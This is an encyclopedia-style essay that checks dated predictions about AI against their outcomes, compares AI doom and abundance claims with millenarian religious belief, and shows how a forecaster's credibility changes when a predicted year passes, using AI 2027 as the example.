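# Dated predictions of doom and salvation in public reactions to AI releases

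## Dated predictions about AI and how they have turned out

A dated prediction is a public claim that a stated event will happen by or during a stated time. When a company releases a new artificial intelligence (AI) system, part of the public reaction usually takes this form. Some people predict that AI will wipe out humanity within a few years, and others that it will end disease or poverty in about the same time. Religious movements have set dates for the end of the world, or for its rescue, for many centuries. Computer scientists have predicted dates for thinking machines since the 1950s, so their record is long enough to check.

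An AI model is a program that has learned its abilities from large amounts of data. A model is released when its maker lets the public or paying customers use it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most mental work as well as people can, but definitions vary, and whether a dated prediction has come true can depend on which one is used. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people at nearly everything. A timeline is a person's or group's estimate of when AI will reach such a milestone.

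Every dated prediction has an event and a time, and many also have a probability or a condition. People who repeat the claim tend to leave out the probability or condition. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026), an online list of 23 failed forecasts, includes one by Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who gave his date only as a modal year, meaning the single most likely year. If a forecaster gives 2028 a 15% chance and every other year less, 2028 is the modal year, but the forecaster still thinks there is an 85% chance that the event will not happen in 2028. The median year, by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, could easily be a decade later.

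### Dates that came too early

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) is a public website that lists failed forecasts, each with a quotation, a deadline and a brief explanation of why it failed. Five of its entries have long been cited often in arguments about AI, but they look rather different when compared with the original texts, many of which Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down in a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

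Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". The Archive dates this to 1965, which makes the deadline 1985, while Muehlhauser dates it to 1960, which makes the deadline 1980. No machine came near that capability by either date. The surrounding passage is about comparative advantage, meaning that people and machines will each do the work at which they are relatively better, even if machines could do all of it. Simon expected people to keep jobs in rough physical settings, some kinds of problem solving, and services that depend on meeting face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon had human-level machines in mind. That seems a little generous, since the sentence about capability has no such limit, but Simon did not predict that human workers would disappear. His 1957 forecast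 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years was more clearly wrong, as this did not happen until 1997.

I. J. Good, a mathematician and former wartime codebreaker, wrote in 1965 that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine" within the twentieth century. He meant a machine that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, which is close to what people now call superintelligence. No one built one, but it is hard to call the prediction falsified, because anyone who calls an event only somewhat more likely than not expects to be wrong nearly half the time. Good's other dates are more informative. Muehlhauser found that Good guessed twenty years in 1959, give or take a factor of one and a half (roughly 1972 to 1989), then 1978 in a 1962 paper, then "c. 1994 ± 10" in 1970. His central date moved from about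 1979 to 1994 in eleven years.

The entry for Marvin Minsky, co-founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the least reliable of the five. It comes from a Life magazine article, *Shaky, the first electronic person*, in which Darrach (1970) wrote that Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky wrote a long rebuttal at the time and called the quotation "made up" in an interview published in 1997. Muehlhauser lists other reasons to distrust the article. It misspells the name of the robot it is about (Shakey), calls Alan Turing "Ronald", and describes the robot as nearly fit to explore the moon when it could barely manage a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, one of the robot's builders, said that many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context.

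Minsky's later claim that he had been a realist all along is not well supported either. He said he had shared a colleague's view that intelligent machines might take anywhere from four to four hundred years, but the earliest evidence Muehlhauser could find for this dates from 1981. In a 1967 book, Minsky wrote that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". Nobody disputes that he wrote this, and the prediction failed. The Archive lists both the 1967 and 1970 quotations, but omits his denial of the second.

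According to the Archive, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that computers would have humanlike abilities by around 2010. This seems to be wrong. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec (1998) gives the successive estimates as ten years in a 1978 article, if someone paid for a crash programme, then twenty years, and then, in the 1988 book *Mind Children*, forty years for a machine costing ten thousand dollars. Forty years from 1988 is 2028, so the prediction is still open. Kirkus Reviews (1988) quotes the book's opening claim that robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years, or by 2038. The book did predict that a ten-million-dollar supercomputer would have enough raw computing power before 2010, which may be the source of the Archive's date. Moravec was extrapolating computing power throughout. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) explains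 that the 1980s method was to estimate the brain's processing speed from the known workings of the retina, and then to read off a chart of falling prices when that much speed would become affordable.

Geoffrey Hinton's forecast is the most recent and the best documented. In 2016 Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years. The Archive gives the deadline as 2021 and omits his next remark, "It might be 10 years", which a radiology trainee quoted in The New Republic (2024). Both deadlines have now passed. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% since 2016 and that there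 is a shortage of them. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) found them still in demand in November 2026.

Joshua Gans, an economist who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction that AI would read scans from the advice to stop training people. Employment figures count heavily against the advice but less against the prediction, because diagnosis takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time, and the profession could grow even if machines did that third better. As evidence on the prediction, Gans cites an article by Deena Mousa, who found that most of the tools look for a single condition in a single type of image, so a radiologist would need dozens to get through a day. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports Hinton's explanation in 2025 that the forecast concerned only image analysis, and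 that it was wrong about the timing but right about the direction. Two years earlier, Hinton had given a new estimate of another 10 or 15 years. The trainee in The New Republic knew people who had chosen other careers because of predictions like this one.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicts that machines will match human intelligence in 2029 and that human and machine intelligence will merge in 2045, in the "Singularity". Neither date has passed. Fisher and Severini (2025) explain his reasoning in *Making AI Inevitable*. Kurzweil argues that each technology improves quickly and then levels off in an S-shaped curve, but is followed by a steeper successor, so overall progress keeps growing exponentially and future dates can be read off the curve. Fisher and Severini also describe how the historian Henry Adams used this approach before computers existed. Starting from the rate at which coal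 output doubled, he concluded in 1909 that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

### What a list of failures leaves out

Of the 23 forecasters on Keenable's list, 22 predicted dates that were too early. Even if every entry is accurate, a list like this cannot show that people who put dates on AI predictions are nearly always too early.

As long as AGI has not arrived, any collection of expired predictions for it will contain only dates that were too early, whether forecasters tend to guess early or late. Suppose that AGI arrives in 2040. Forecasts of 2010 and 2025 have already failed. A forecast of 2100 would be off by sixty years, more than either of those, but nobody could prove it wrong until 2040.

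The Archive's categories add to the problem. It marks each prediction as either "closed (falsified)" or "open", with no category for predictions that came true. It also has no category for a forecast that was technically correct but nineteen years off, such as one that something would happen by 2045 when it happened in 2026.

Lists of predictions also depend on whose forecasts are included. Keenable calls its list a curated sample and allows one entry per person. Muehlhauser examined a more systematic collection of 65 forecasts and found that about 70% came from just three sources: the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one enthusiast interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Most early papers on AI gave no date. Muehlhauser suspects that researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write their expectations down.

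### Predictions that AI would be slower

Some predictions put an AI achievement too late, but they are harder to find. The only one on Keenable's list is from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that computers could not play competent chess and then lost to a chess program in 1967. Dreyfus set no date, and Muehlhauser, after reading the 1965 report in which Dreyfus attacked the AI methods of the day, judged the critique largely correct. A better example is the astrophysicist Piet Hut, who told the New York Times in 1997 that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at the board game Go, which happened nineteen years later.

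Surveys are a fairer test than anecdotes because they record every respondent's answer, whether hasty or cautious. In the oldest survey Muehlhauser found, from 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would reach adult human level. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% between 20 and 50 years, and 42% more than 50 years. No computer had reached that level by 2022, so the most sceptical group was right and the majority's estimates were too early.

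More recently, experts have moved their predictions earlier. In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed a large group of AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", which it defines as AI that can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. Sarma and colleagues report a median date of 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The median for "full automation of labor", when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply, moved from 2164 to 2116.

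The sixty-nine-year gap between those two medians is hard to explain, since a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Sarma and colleagues also note that rewording a question can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years, about as much as the whole revision. They trust the revision's direction much more than any particular year because it showed up across several definitions and forecasting methods. But the revision is a change of opinion, and no event has yet shown whether the old date or the new one was closer.

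In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, the median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, expected it by 2050. The survey defines AGI as a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of the institute's panel agree that it has. The target and panel differ from those in the 2023 survey, so the later date is not evidence that experts have pushed back their forecasts. Forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction site, expect AGI much sooner. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, as of February 2026 they gave it a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, and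 their median had once been fifty years away.

Forecasts over a year or so are easier to score. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a group of forecasters, half of whom expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Their median forecast for tests of AI research skills in 2025 was mostly accurate, so on that point at least, the people with short timelines did not expect progress too soon. Anyone who expected Tier 4 of Epoch AI's FrontierMath, its hardest set of mathematical problems, to remain difficult for AI for two years was wrong. The best AI score was about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025, and the technology outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026.

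In December 2026 the strongest public models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in November that the length of task they can handle is doubling about every 3.6 months. But OpenAI's agents, working without help, failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that its staff gave them in October.

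## What makes an expectation apocalyptic or salvific

Most of the people who set those dates were scientists and engineers making forecasts about machines, but critics often compare them with prophets who announced the end of the world. Scholars of religion have examined this comparison closely, and how well it holds depends on what they count as an expectation of the end.

An expectation is millenarian if the people who hold it think that something will soon end the present world and replace it with a transformed one. The word comes from the Latin for a thousand, because the Book of Revelation describes a thousand-year reign of Christ and the martyrs before the last judgement. Millenarian hopes usually come with fears, since the old world has to go before the new one can begin. Apocalyptic describes the feared catastrophe, and salvific describes the hoped-for rescue. Some scholars use these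 words differently. In *Millenarianism*, Svenungsson treats millenarianism as one variety of apocalypticism, defined as the belief that history follows a fixed course, that the present age is close to a crisis, and that good will then defeat evil. Svenungsson also concedes that any exact definition is partly a matter of choice.

### Cohn's definition and Wessinger's changes to it

The usual starting point is a definition by Norman Cohn, a historian who studied revolutionary sects in medieval Europe in *The Pursuit of the Millennium* (1957). Wessinger (2005), in *New Religious Movements*, quotes it from the 1970 edition. Cohn's millenarians expect a salvation with five features:

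- It is collective: the faithful enjoy it as a group.
- It is earthly: it happens in this world and not in heaven.
- It is imminent: it comes soon and suddenly.
- It is total: it makes life on earth perfect, where a reform would only improve it.
- It is miraculous: supernatural powers bring it about or help to.

All five of Cohn's features describe a salvation, so someone who expects only a catastrophe, with nothing good afterwards, does not hold a millenarian belief in his sense.

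Not all scholars include the miraculous feature. *Millenarianism in Ancient Judaism*, in the Critical Dictionary of Apocalyptic and Millenarian Movements, gives Cohn's definition with only the other four features, alongside a similar definition by the sociologist Yonina Talmon that also has no supernatural element. This matters for AI because people expect humans, rather than God, to build it.

Wessinger, a historian of religion, loosens this feature and drops the requirement that salvation be earthly. Members of Heaven's Gate, who killed themselves in California in 1997, expected to leave Earth for a spacecraft and receive new extraterrestrial bodies. They thought of their rescuers as living beings who obeyed natural laws. Wessinger therefore defines millennialism, her word for millenarian belief, as belief in an imminent transition to a collective salvation, earthly or heavenly, accomplished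 by "superhuman" agencies. A superintelligence would be superhuman by definition, but Wessinger has in mind unseen beings who contact chosen people, and a machine that a company builds and sells is rather different.

Wessinger also distinguishes two patterns. Catastrophic millennialists think people are too corrupt to reform, so the old order must be violently destroyed. Progressive millennialists think things are getting better and that people can build the perfected society themselves if they follow a divine or superhuman plan. Believers can move from one pattern to the other. The Holy Order of MANS, which began among Californian hippies in the 1960s, had a hopeful outlook at first but became more catastrophic in its beliefs after anti-cult campaigners opposed it.

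### Scholars who find this form in talk about AI

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, gave the comparison its best-known name in *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008), which identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation from the world, the wish for a heavenly new one, and a purified body to live in there. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) found all three in popular science books, mainly two by Hans Moravec and two by Ray Kurzweil. Ancient writers thought that evil made good people suffer, that God would soon defeat it, and that the righteous would receive glorified bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil write that people suffer because their bodies learn slowly, forget quickly and die, that evolution will soon overcome these limits, and that people will copy their minds into machines and live forever. They also expect to raise the dead by simulating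 each person so exactly that the copy would count as the same person.

The parallel is close, and Geraci notes that Kurzweil himself called his work a "spiritual quest". But Geraci selects authors who fit the pattern, so their books cannot show how common such beliefs are among AI researchers or the public. His evidence of popularity includes a Rolling Stone profile of Kurzweil, whose author did not share Kurzweil's views, and sold-out festival screenings of a film about Kurzweil. These show that people were curious about him, but not that they agreed with him. Geraci also argues that religion shapes how people receive technology, because Japan, where Shinto priests performed rites for new factory robots, produced a friendlier picture of robots than the United States did. But the two countries differ in many other ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of religion.

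The anthropologist Beth Singler studied people rather than books. One of her two cases was a two-day conference in Britain for transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome suffering, ageing and death. About sixty people attended. When Singler remarked that their search for an ultimate good sounded like religious talk about God, the attendees strongly denied it. The other case was LessWrong, an online forum about rationality founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 2010 a member argued that a future superintelligence might punish anyone who had known it was possible and had not helped to create it. Yudkowsky wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to some readers and banned the topic. Other members said they had heard the same idea in Sunday school.

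Unlike reading Kurzweil's books, fieldwork of this kind can show that a fear is real to the people who have it and how they justify it to each other, but not how many others share it. Singler attended one conference, and on the forum she could see only what members chose to post. She cites the forum's 2016 survey, in which 84% of those who answered the question about religion held no religious views, so most of them would reject any religious pattern in their thinking.

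Crockford (2021), *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism*, is a dictionary article based on other people's research, so it offers no new evidence about believers. Crockford acknowledges using "millenarianism" loosely, for any sudden change that people expect either to perfect humanity or to destroy it. This definition covers both hopes and fears, but it also includes eugenics, the freezing of corpses for later revival, and a UFO religion that claimed to have cloned a baby. The category is so wide that placing AI in it is not very informative. Her most useful point is that Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers thought the present order was morally evil, whereas the AI authors think it is ignorant and inadequate, and expect evolution and technology to do what God does in the older texts.

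Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh (2026), in *Prophetic memory*, deal with more recent and gloomier material. They argue that technology executives, scientists and writers unknowingly repeat the speech and conduct of biblical prophets, and gain authority by doing so. Their evidence is social media posts, books, interviews and news articles. According to a note, they searched for AI together with words such as "apocalypse" and "end times", began with people prominent in the press in 2023, and followed leads from there. Such a search will find apocalyptic talk whether it is common or rare, and they say they did not aim for a comprehensive analysis.

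Some of the quotations are also weaker evidence than they look. In one, Yudkowsky tells a Guardian journalist that humanity's remaining time looks "more like five years than 50 years", but the comparisons with the films *Terminator* and *The Matrix* that follow are the journalist's. In another, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicts in 2022 that language models will soon seriously challenge Google's search business. Lagerkvist and colleagues treat his phrase "we'll see in the coming years" as an echo of the Hebrew words for a prophet as one who sees. They admit that the phrase is commonplace but argue that the speaker makes it significant. When the historian Yuval Noah Harari denies being a prophet, they count this as prophetic because Amos also denied it. If both claiming to be a prophet and denying it count as prophetic, it is hard to think of anything a technology executive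 could say that would not.

### Four cases against five features

Cohn's list allows a stricter test, because a claim can fail it. The table applies it to two hopeful claims and two fearful ones.

| Feature | Kurzweil's Singularity | Yudkowsky and Soares's book | The 2023 extinction statement | Altman's promise of abundance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective | Yes | Everyone shares the same fate, but it is death | A risk to everyone, with no salvation | Yes |
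| Earthly | At first, then virtual and cosmic | Yes | Yes | Mostly, with colonies in space |
| Imminent | 2045, with a milestone in 2029 | Whenever someone builds superintelligence | No date | Within a hundred years |
| Total | Yes | Yes, as destruction | Only if the risk comes about | Close to it |
| Miraculous | Superhuman machines, no god | Superhuman machines, no god | No | No, people do it with technology |

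Kurzweil's Singularity fits best. In a passage quoted by CTNS, the Center for Theology and the Natural Sciences, Kurzweil expects the merger of people and machines to increase human intelligence "millions-fold". The theologian William Grassie, whom CTNS also quotes, calls the Singularity movement "a kind of secular religion". In Wessinger's terms it is progressive, because people do the work and evolution supplies the plan. Crockford reports that Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs, with the Singularity at the end of the fifth. The basis of the prediction does not fit, because Kurzweil extrapolates from measured trends. Evidence that those trends are ending would weaken his prediction, but it would not weaken a prophecy based on revelation. Gordon Moore, whose observation about the growth of computing power Kurzweil relies on, said in 2015 that he expected that growth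 to level off within about a decade.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, fits much less well, although it is far more frightening. They argue that developers train AI systems without understanding them and cannot reliably choose their goals, so a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They want governments to stop its development. The catastrophe is total, but nobody is saved, and if governments do as they ask, ordinary life continues. Wessinger mentions the folklorist Daniel Wojcik's study of American apocalyptic belief, which describes secular, fatalistic expectations without redemption, especially about nuclear weapons. The book is closer to those than to the beliefs of Cohn's sects, except that it is not fatalistic. It also doesn't commit to a year. Yudkowsky's estimate in the Guardian, which he said could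 be two years or ten, does sound imminent, but he gave it separately, and only as what he would say if forced to give probabilities. His earlier hope for a "friendly" superintelligence that would share human values is much closer to an expectation of salvation.

The one-sentence extinction statement of May 2023 hardly counts as millenarian. Its signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It includes no date, saved group or transformed world, and asking people to reduce a risk implies that the outcome isn't fixed. A definition of millenarianism broad enough to include this statement would also include most public warnings about nuclear war.

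Altman signed the statement, but he also promises abundance. In 2017 he wrote that the way to bring back optimism about the future was to "use technology to create abundance". In a 2022 post, which Lagerkvist and colleagues quote with cuts, he said that people could build AGI, colonise space and cure all human diseases, and that progress in the next hundred years would exceed all progress since the control of fire. This promise is collective and close to total, so it is salvific in the ordinary sense. But a century is hardly "soon and suddenly", and people do the work.

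Lagerkvist and colleagues find the same mixture of doom and salvation in Altman as in the Hebrew prophets. A simpler explanation is that anyone who thinks a technology is very powerful will tend to expect both large benefits and large dangers from it. Lagerkvist and colleagues also say that doom stories seem to attract investment, but they give no figures.

### Does the resemblance show that the fear is false?

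Some critics go further and treat the resemblance as a reason to dismiss the fear. Written out in full, the argument would run like this:

1. Predictions that AI will soon kill everyone have the form of millenarian beliefs.
2. Every millenarian prediction whose date has passed has turned out to be false.
3. A new prediction with the same form is as unreliable as the old ones.
4. So the prediction that AI will soon kill everyone is almost certainly false.

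Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, comes close to treating the resemblance between AI warnings and millenarian stories as evidence that the warnings are false. Thelot describes six stages of these stories, from a soiled world through prophecy, tribulation, mortal danger and rescue to utopia, and matches each with something in talk about AI. Thelot also mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for the apocalypse. Thelot concludes that because of these similarities "the warnings are of less concern in the making of policy". This stops short of calling the warnings false, but it only follows if the resemblance makes them less likely to be true.

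The claim that the two forms match is weaker than it looks, because Thelot builds the six stages from the beliefs of people who disagree with each other. The wish to escape the body and the final utopia come from enthusiasts such as Kurzweil, while the warnings of extinction come mostly from people who want to stop them. Thelot writes that paradise requires the cataclysm in both the Christian and the AI story. This poorly describes the view of Yudkowsky and Soares, who want to prevent the cataclysm.

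People also choose whom to call apocalyptic. Crossley's *Is Everything We Don't Like "Apocalyptic?"* (2024) traces how Cohn, writing during the Cold War, linked medieval sects to Nazism and Soviet communism and contrasted them all with liberal democracy. Later writers applied the same framework to the Islamic State and to the environmental group Extinction Rebellion, and British journalists described supporters of the left-wing politician Jeremy Corbyn as an apocalyptic cult. CenSAMM's *Millenarianism, Millennialism, Chiliasm, and Millenarism* (2021) similarly warns that liberal politicians and writers have used this language to discredit rivals on both left and right. Calling a group "millenarian" can therefore imply a judgment before anyone has looked at the evidence, though this doesn't show that Cohn was wrong about any particular sect.

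The record of failure is real, and a reviewer of Cohn in The New York Review of Books called it a "melancholy record of 100 percent failure". But predictions that everyone will die could only add failures to the record, because nobody would survive to write down a success. A list of expired dates for AGI is limited in the same way, since it can contain only failures. The record counts for more against predictions of a rescue, or of a disaster that leaves witnesses, because people would have noticed if Christ had returned on the announced day. Even for extinction, the record shows that hundreds of sincere and confident people were wrong, so sincerity and confidence are poor evidence that a prediction is right.

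The argument is weakest where it infers that a prediction is unreliable from its apocalyptic form. Most of the old predictions failed because they relied on methods, such as calculations from scripture, that give no information about the future. Whether the case for danger from AI is any better depends on facts about AI systems, which nobody can learn from the Book of Revelation or the psychology of its readers. In the late 1980s the Church Universal and Triumphant, an American religious group whose leader claimed to have revelations, warned of nuclear Armageddon. The war did not come, but the missiles existed and could have killed a great many people, and a sober official's warning about them would have sounded broadly similar.

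Showing that a belief descends from religion would not settle whether it is true either, and descent is harder to show than resemblance. Svenungsson describes a long dispute about such descent. After the Second World War, the philosopher Karl Löwith traced modern political utopias back to Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century abbot who divided history into three ages. The philosopher Hans Blumenberg replied that a parallel between a religious idea and a modern one does not prove that the first produced the second, because people in different periods may face the same problems and come up with similar answers. Geraci writes that ideas such as mind uploading help shape public discussion of robots whether or not they are plausible, and does not make the argument from form.

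A more modest argument still holds. If people are drawn to stories about the end of the world regardless of the evidence, then the number of people who believe such a story, and how strongly they feel about it, are weak evidence that it is true. The same applies to promises of abundance, which critics who use the comparison only against warnings of doom tend to forget. This reasoning doesn't count against the arguments for either kind of prediction.

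### What the resemblance can say about behaviour

The resemblance is more useful for predicting how groups will act than for judging whether their beliefs are true, because people can act in similar ways on true and false beliefs. Wessinger's main finding is that most millenarians are peaceful. They wait, try to convert others and sometimes withdraw from society. They also tend to divide people into good and evil. Those who expect a catastrophe often expect it less strongly as they grow more comfortable in society, and more strongly when they face opposition. If the same pattern holds for groups worried about AI, mocking or prosecuting them would probably harden their views, while a hearing from officials would probably calm them.

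Violence comes mostly from particular kinds of group. Wessinger calls some of them fragile, meaning that they are under pressure from inside, such as dissent, debt or an ailing leader, and usually also from outside, through lawsuits, hostile neighbours or the police. Their members turn to violence to protect a goal that seems to be slipping away. Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, was a fragile group with an inner circle of scientists and doctors, so technical education did not prevent the violence. Wessinger also stresses how hard it is to leave a group once a member has given it their home, work, friends and family.

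These findings have two limits. Wessinger notes that most research on millennialism is about catastrophic movements, because they produce dramatic failures and sometimes horrifying violence, so the cases can't be used to estimate a rate of violence. Also, many of the groups she describes had a leader who claimed revelation and members who lived together, while most people who worry about AI share only some websites and opinions. The predictions are most likely to apply to small, closed groups whose members have given up a great deal, whether they hope for superintelligence or fear it.

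The comparison also helps in guessing who the prophets will be. Cohn thought millenarian preachers were mostly renegade clergy who stirred up the rootless poor. According to Svenungsson, later historians found that the people who spread such ideas were more often educated and well placed, such as court officials and scribes, and that they used the ideas to defend the existing order about as often as to attack it. Chief executives who promise abundance would fit this later description.

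### Warnings that are meant to prevent the event

Wessinger uses the term "avertive apocalypticism" for a kind of catastrophic belief in which a prophet predicts destruction but says people can still prevent it. Elizabeth Clare Prophet, who led the Church Universal and Triumphant, taught that members could avert nuclear war by chanting decrees to spiritual masters. Veronica Leuken, a Catholic visionary in New York, said that a fireball and a third world war would come unless people returned to God.

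Lagerkvist and colleagues point out that in the Hebrew Bible the presence of a prophet was a reason for hope even when the message was doom, because it meant that God still cared and that people might yet escape. In *When AI Prophecy Fails*, a short conference piece, Singler (2018) complains that discussions of prophecy pay too much attention to whether a date was right. She argues that the psychologist Leon Festinger, who studied a small group waiting for the world to end, overlooked the moral commentary in its prophet's messages. Her counterexample is Jeremiah, who warned people about their behaviour and where it would lead. In Jeremiah 18, God says that if he announces he will destroy a nation and it gives up its evil ways, he will change his mind.

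The clearest example is Jonah, who announces in the Assyrian city of Nineveh that it will fall in forty days, with no condition attached. The people fast and put on sackcloth, the king orders everyone to give up violence, and God spares the city. By the definition used for AI forecasts, Jonah made a dated prediction that failed, but in the story his warning served its purpose.

Lagerkvist and colleagues list three biblical marks of a false prophet: speaking for the wrong god, speaking without being sent, and making predictions that do not come true. Jonah would be a false prophet by the third mark. Judging every warning by whether the event happened therefore condemns the warnings that prevented it along with the baseless ones.

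Conditional warnings, however, make an easy excuse. When nuclear war did not come, members of Prophet's church could credit their chanting, and nobody could prove them wrong. An outsider can still ask whether people did what the warner asked and whether it could have made any difference. Chanting has no known effect on missiles. A treaty that stopped companies from building superintelligence would remove the danger that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, so humanity's survival under such a treaty would not count against their book. But if a company built a superintelligence by current methods and people went on living for decades, the book's claim would be wrong.

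Even then, the answers may not settle how much a warning achieved. Crockford recalls the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because their programs stored years as two digits. Very few did, but programmers had spent years correcting the dates. The small number of failures therefore does not show that the warning was mistaken or how bad things would have been without the repairs.

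## Prophecies, forecasts and scenarios, tested on AI 2027

Jonah gave no odds when he announced the fall of Nineveh, but many people who make dated predictions about AI do give odds, or offer the date as part of one possible story. How much a missed date should count against them depends on what they committed to. The best-documented case is *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the near future of AI that a small research group published in April 2025. Several news outlets later wrote that its lead author had postponed the end of the world. The group replies that it was never confident of any year, and its forecasts have since returned to 2027.

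### What the author of a date commits to

A prophecy here is a claim that an event is certain to happen by a stated time, as when a preacher announces the day of Christ's return. If the time passes without the event, the prophecy was wrong. (The biblical meaning is wider and includes conditional warnings such as Jeremiah's.) A forecast spreads probability over many dates and usually leaves some for the possibility that the event never happens, so a date that passes without the event can count against the forecast without refuting it. A scenario is one detailed path among the many that events might take. Its author claims that the path is plausible, and perhaps that its main features are likelier than the alternatives, but not that all of it will come true.

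A detailed scenario almost never comes true in full, because each added detail makes it less probable. If a scenario has ten independent details and each has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%. Vague statements are more likely to be true, but readers can only argue usefully with specific ones. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, described this trade-off in episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast about AI safety research.

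Picking the most likely event at every step does not solve the problem either. Lifland gives the example of a startling event with a 3% chance of happening in any given month. A writer who always chose the most likely outcome would leave it out every month, even though the chance of it happening at least once in two years is about 52%. The finished story would therefore be calmer than the world will probably be. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably contains too few startling events, though critics would have attacked each one it included.

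Some dated claims are hard to classify because they don't give a clear probability. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has predicted AGI by early 2027. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, notes in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* that some of the company's statements, such as "we expect", suggest a probability above 50%, while others do not. Redwood expected it to be clear by the middle of 2027 that the prediction had failed. If it fails, Anthropic could say it only meant that AGI by then was a serious possibility, and nobody could prove otherwise.

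### The most likely year and the middle year

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029, 8% in 2030 and 6% in 2031, and leaves 39% for later years or never. The modal year is 2027, the most likely single year. The median year is 2030, when the cumulative chance passes 50%, rising from 47% to 55%.

Both years describe the same forecast. Forecasts of AI milestones are usually lopsided in this way, because an unreached milestone can come no sooner than tomorrow but could take many decades. The mode therefore tends to come before the median. If a journalist reported this forecaster's mode in one article and the median in the next, readers would think the forecast had slipped by three years, even though it had not changed.

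### What an empty date proves

When a predicted date passes without the event, a reader can judge the forecaster against a rival by comparing the probability each gave to that result. Suppose the forecaster gave the event a 25% chance of happening by the date and the rival gave it 5%. The forecaster then gave a 75% chance to nothing happening, and the rival 95%. Dividing 0.75 by 0.95 gives 0.79, so the odds favouring the forecaster over the rival should fall by about a fifth. A reader who began by trusting the two equally should now favour the rival only slightly, by 56% to 44%.

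A prophet who had given the event a 99% chance loses far more credibility. The prophet had put 1% on the actual result, against the rival's 95%, and 0.01 divided by 0.95 is about 0.01. The same reader should now think it about 99% likely that the rival was the better guide.

If the event does happen, the odds in the forecaster's favour rise fivefold (0.25 divided by 0.05), which would take a reader who started at even odds to 83%. The prophet's odds would rise about twentyfold, so prophets who turn out to be right look very impressive. How much their success means depends on how many other people were guessing. If a hundred people each announce a different year with complete certainty, one of them may well be right without knowing anything.

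A forecaster loses little credibility when one date passes without the predicted event, but the losses multiply. After three such misses on unrelated questions, the forecaster has about half of the original credibility left, and after ten about a tenth. Someone who keeps giving 25% to things that never happen will eventually be as discredited as the prophet, though it takes longer.

If the event does not happen in 2027, the forecaster should also change the probabilities for later dates. A forecaster who gave 2027 a 20% chance, and has learned nothing except that the event did not happen, should divide the probability of each remaining possibility by 0.80, the chance originally given to the event not happening that year.

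| Year | Chance before 2027 | Chance after an empty 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 0% |
| 2028 | 15% | 18.75% |
| 2029 | 12% | 15% |
| 2030 | 8% | 10% |
| 2031 | 6% | 7.5% |
| Later or never | 39% | 48.75% |

The mode has moved from 2027 to 2028 and the median from 2030 to 2031. A forecaster who does everything correctly will therefore postpone the date when a year passes without the event, which looks much like what a prophet does. But the chance that the event happens by the end of 2030 has dropped from 55% to about 44%, and an honest forecaster has to report that drop, whereas a prophet who picks a new date is as certain of it as of the old one.

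Even if the event does not happen in 2027, other news that year could change the forecast. Rapid progress could raise the probabilities for later years enough to move the median earlier, and slow progress could move it later than the table shows. If the probabilities are honest, the forecaster cannot know beforehand which way they will move on average, because anyone already sure of an upward revision next year should make it now. Before 2027 begins, there is a 20% chance that the event will happen that year, which would raise the figure for 2030 to 100%, and an 80% chance that the figure will fall to 44%. Together these average out at the original 55%.

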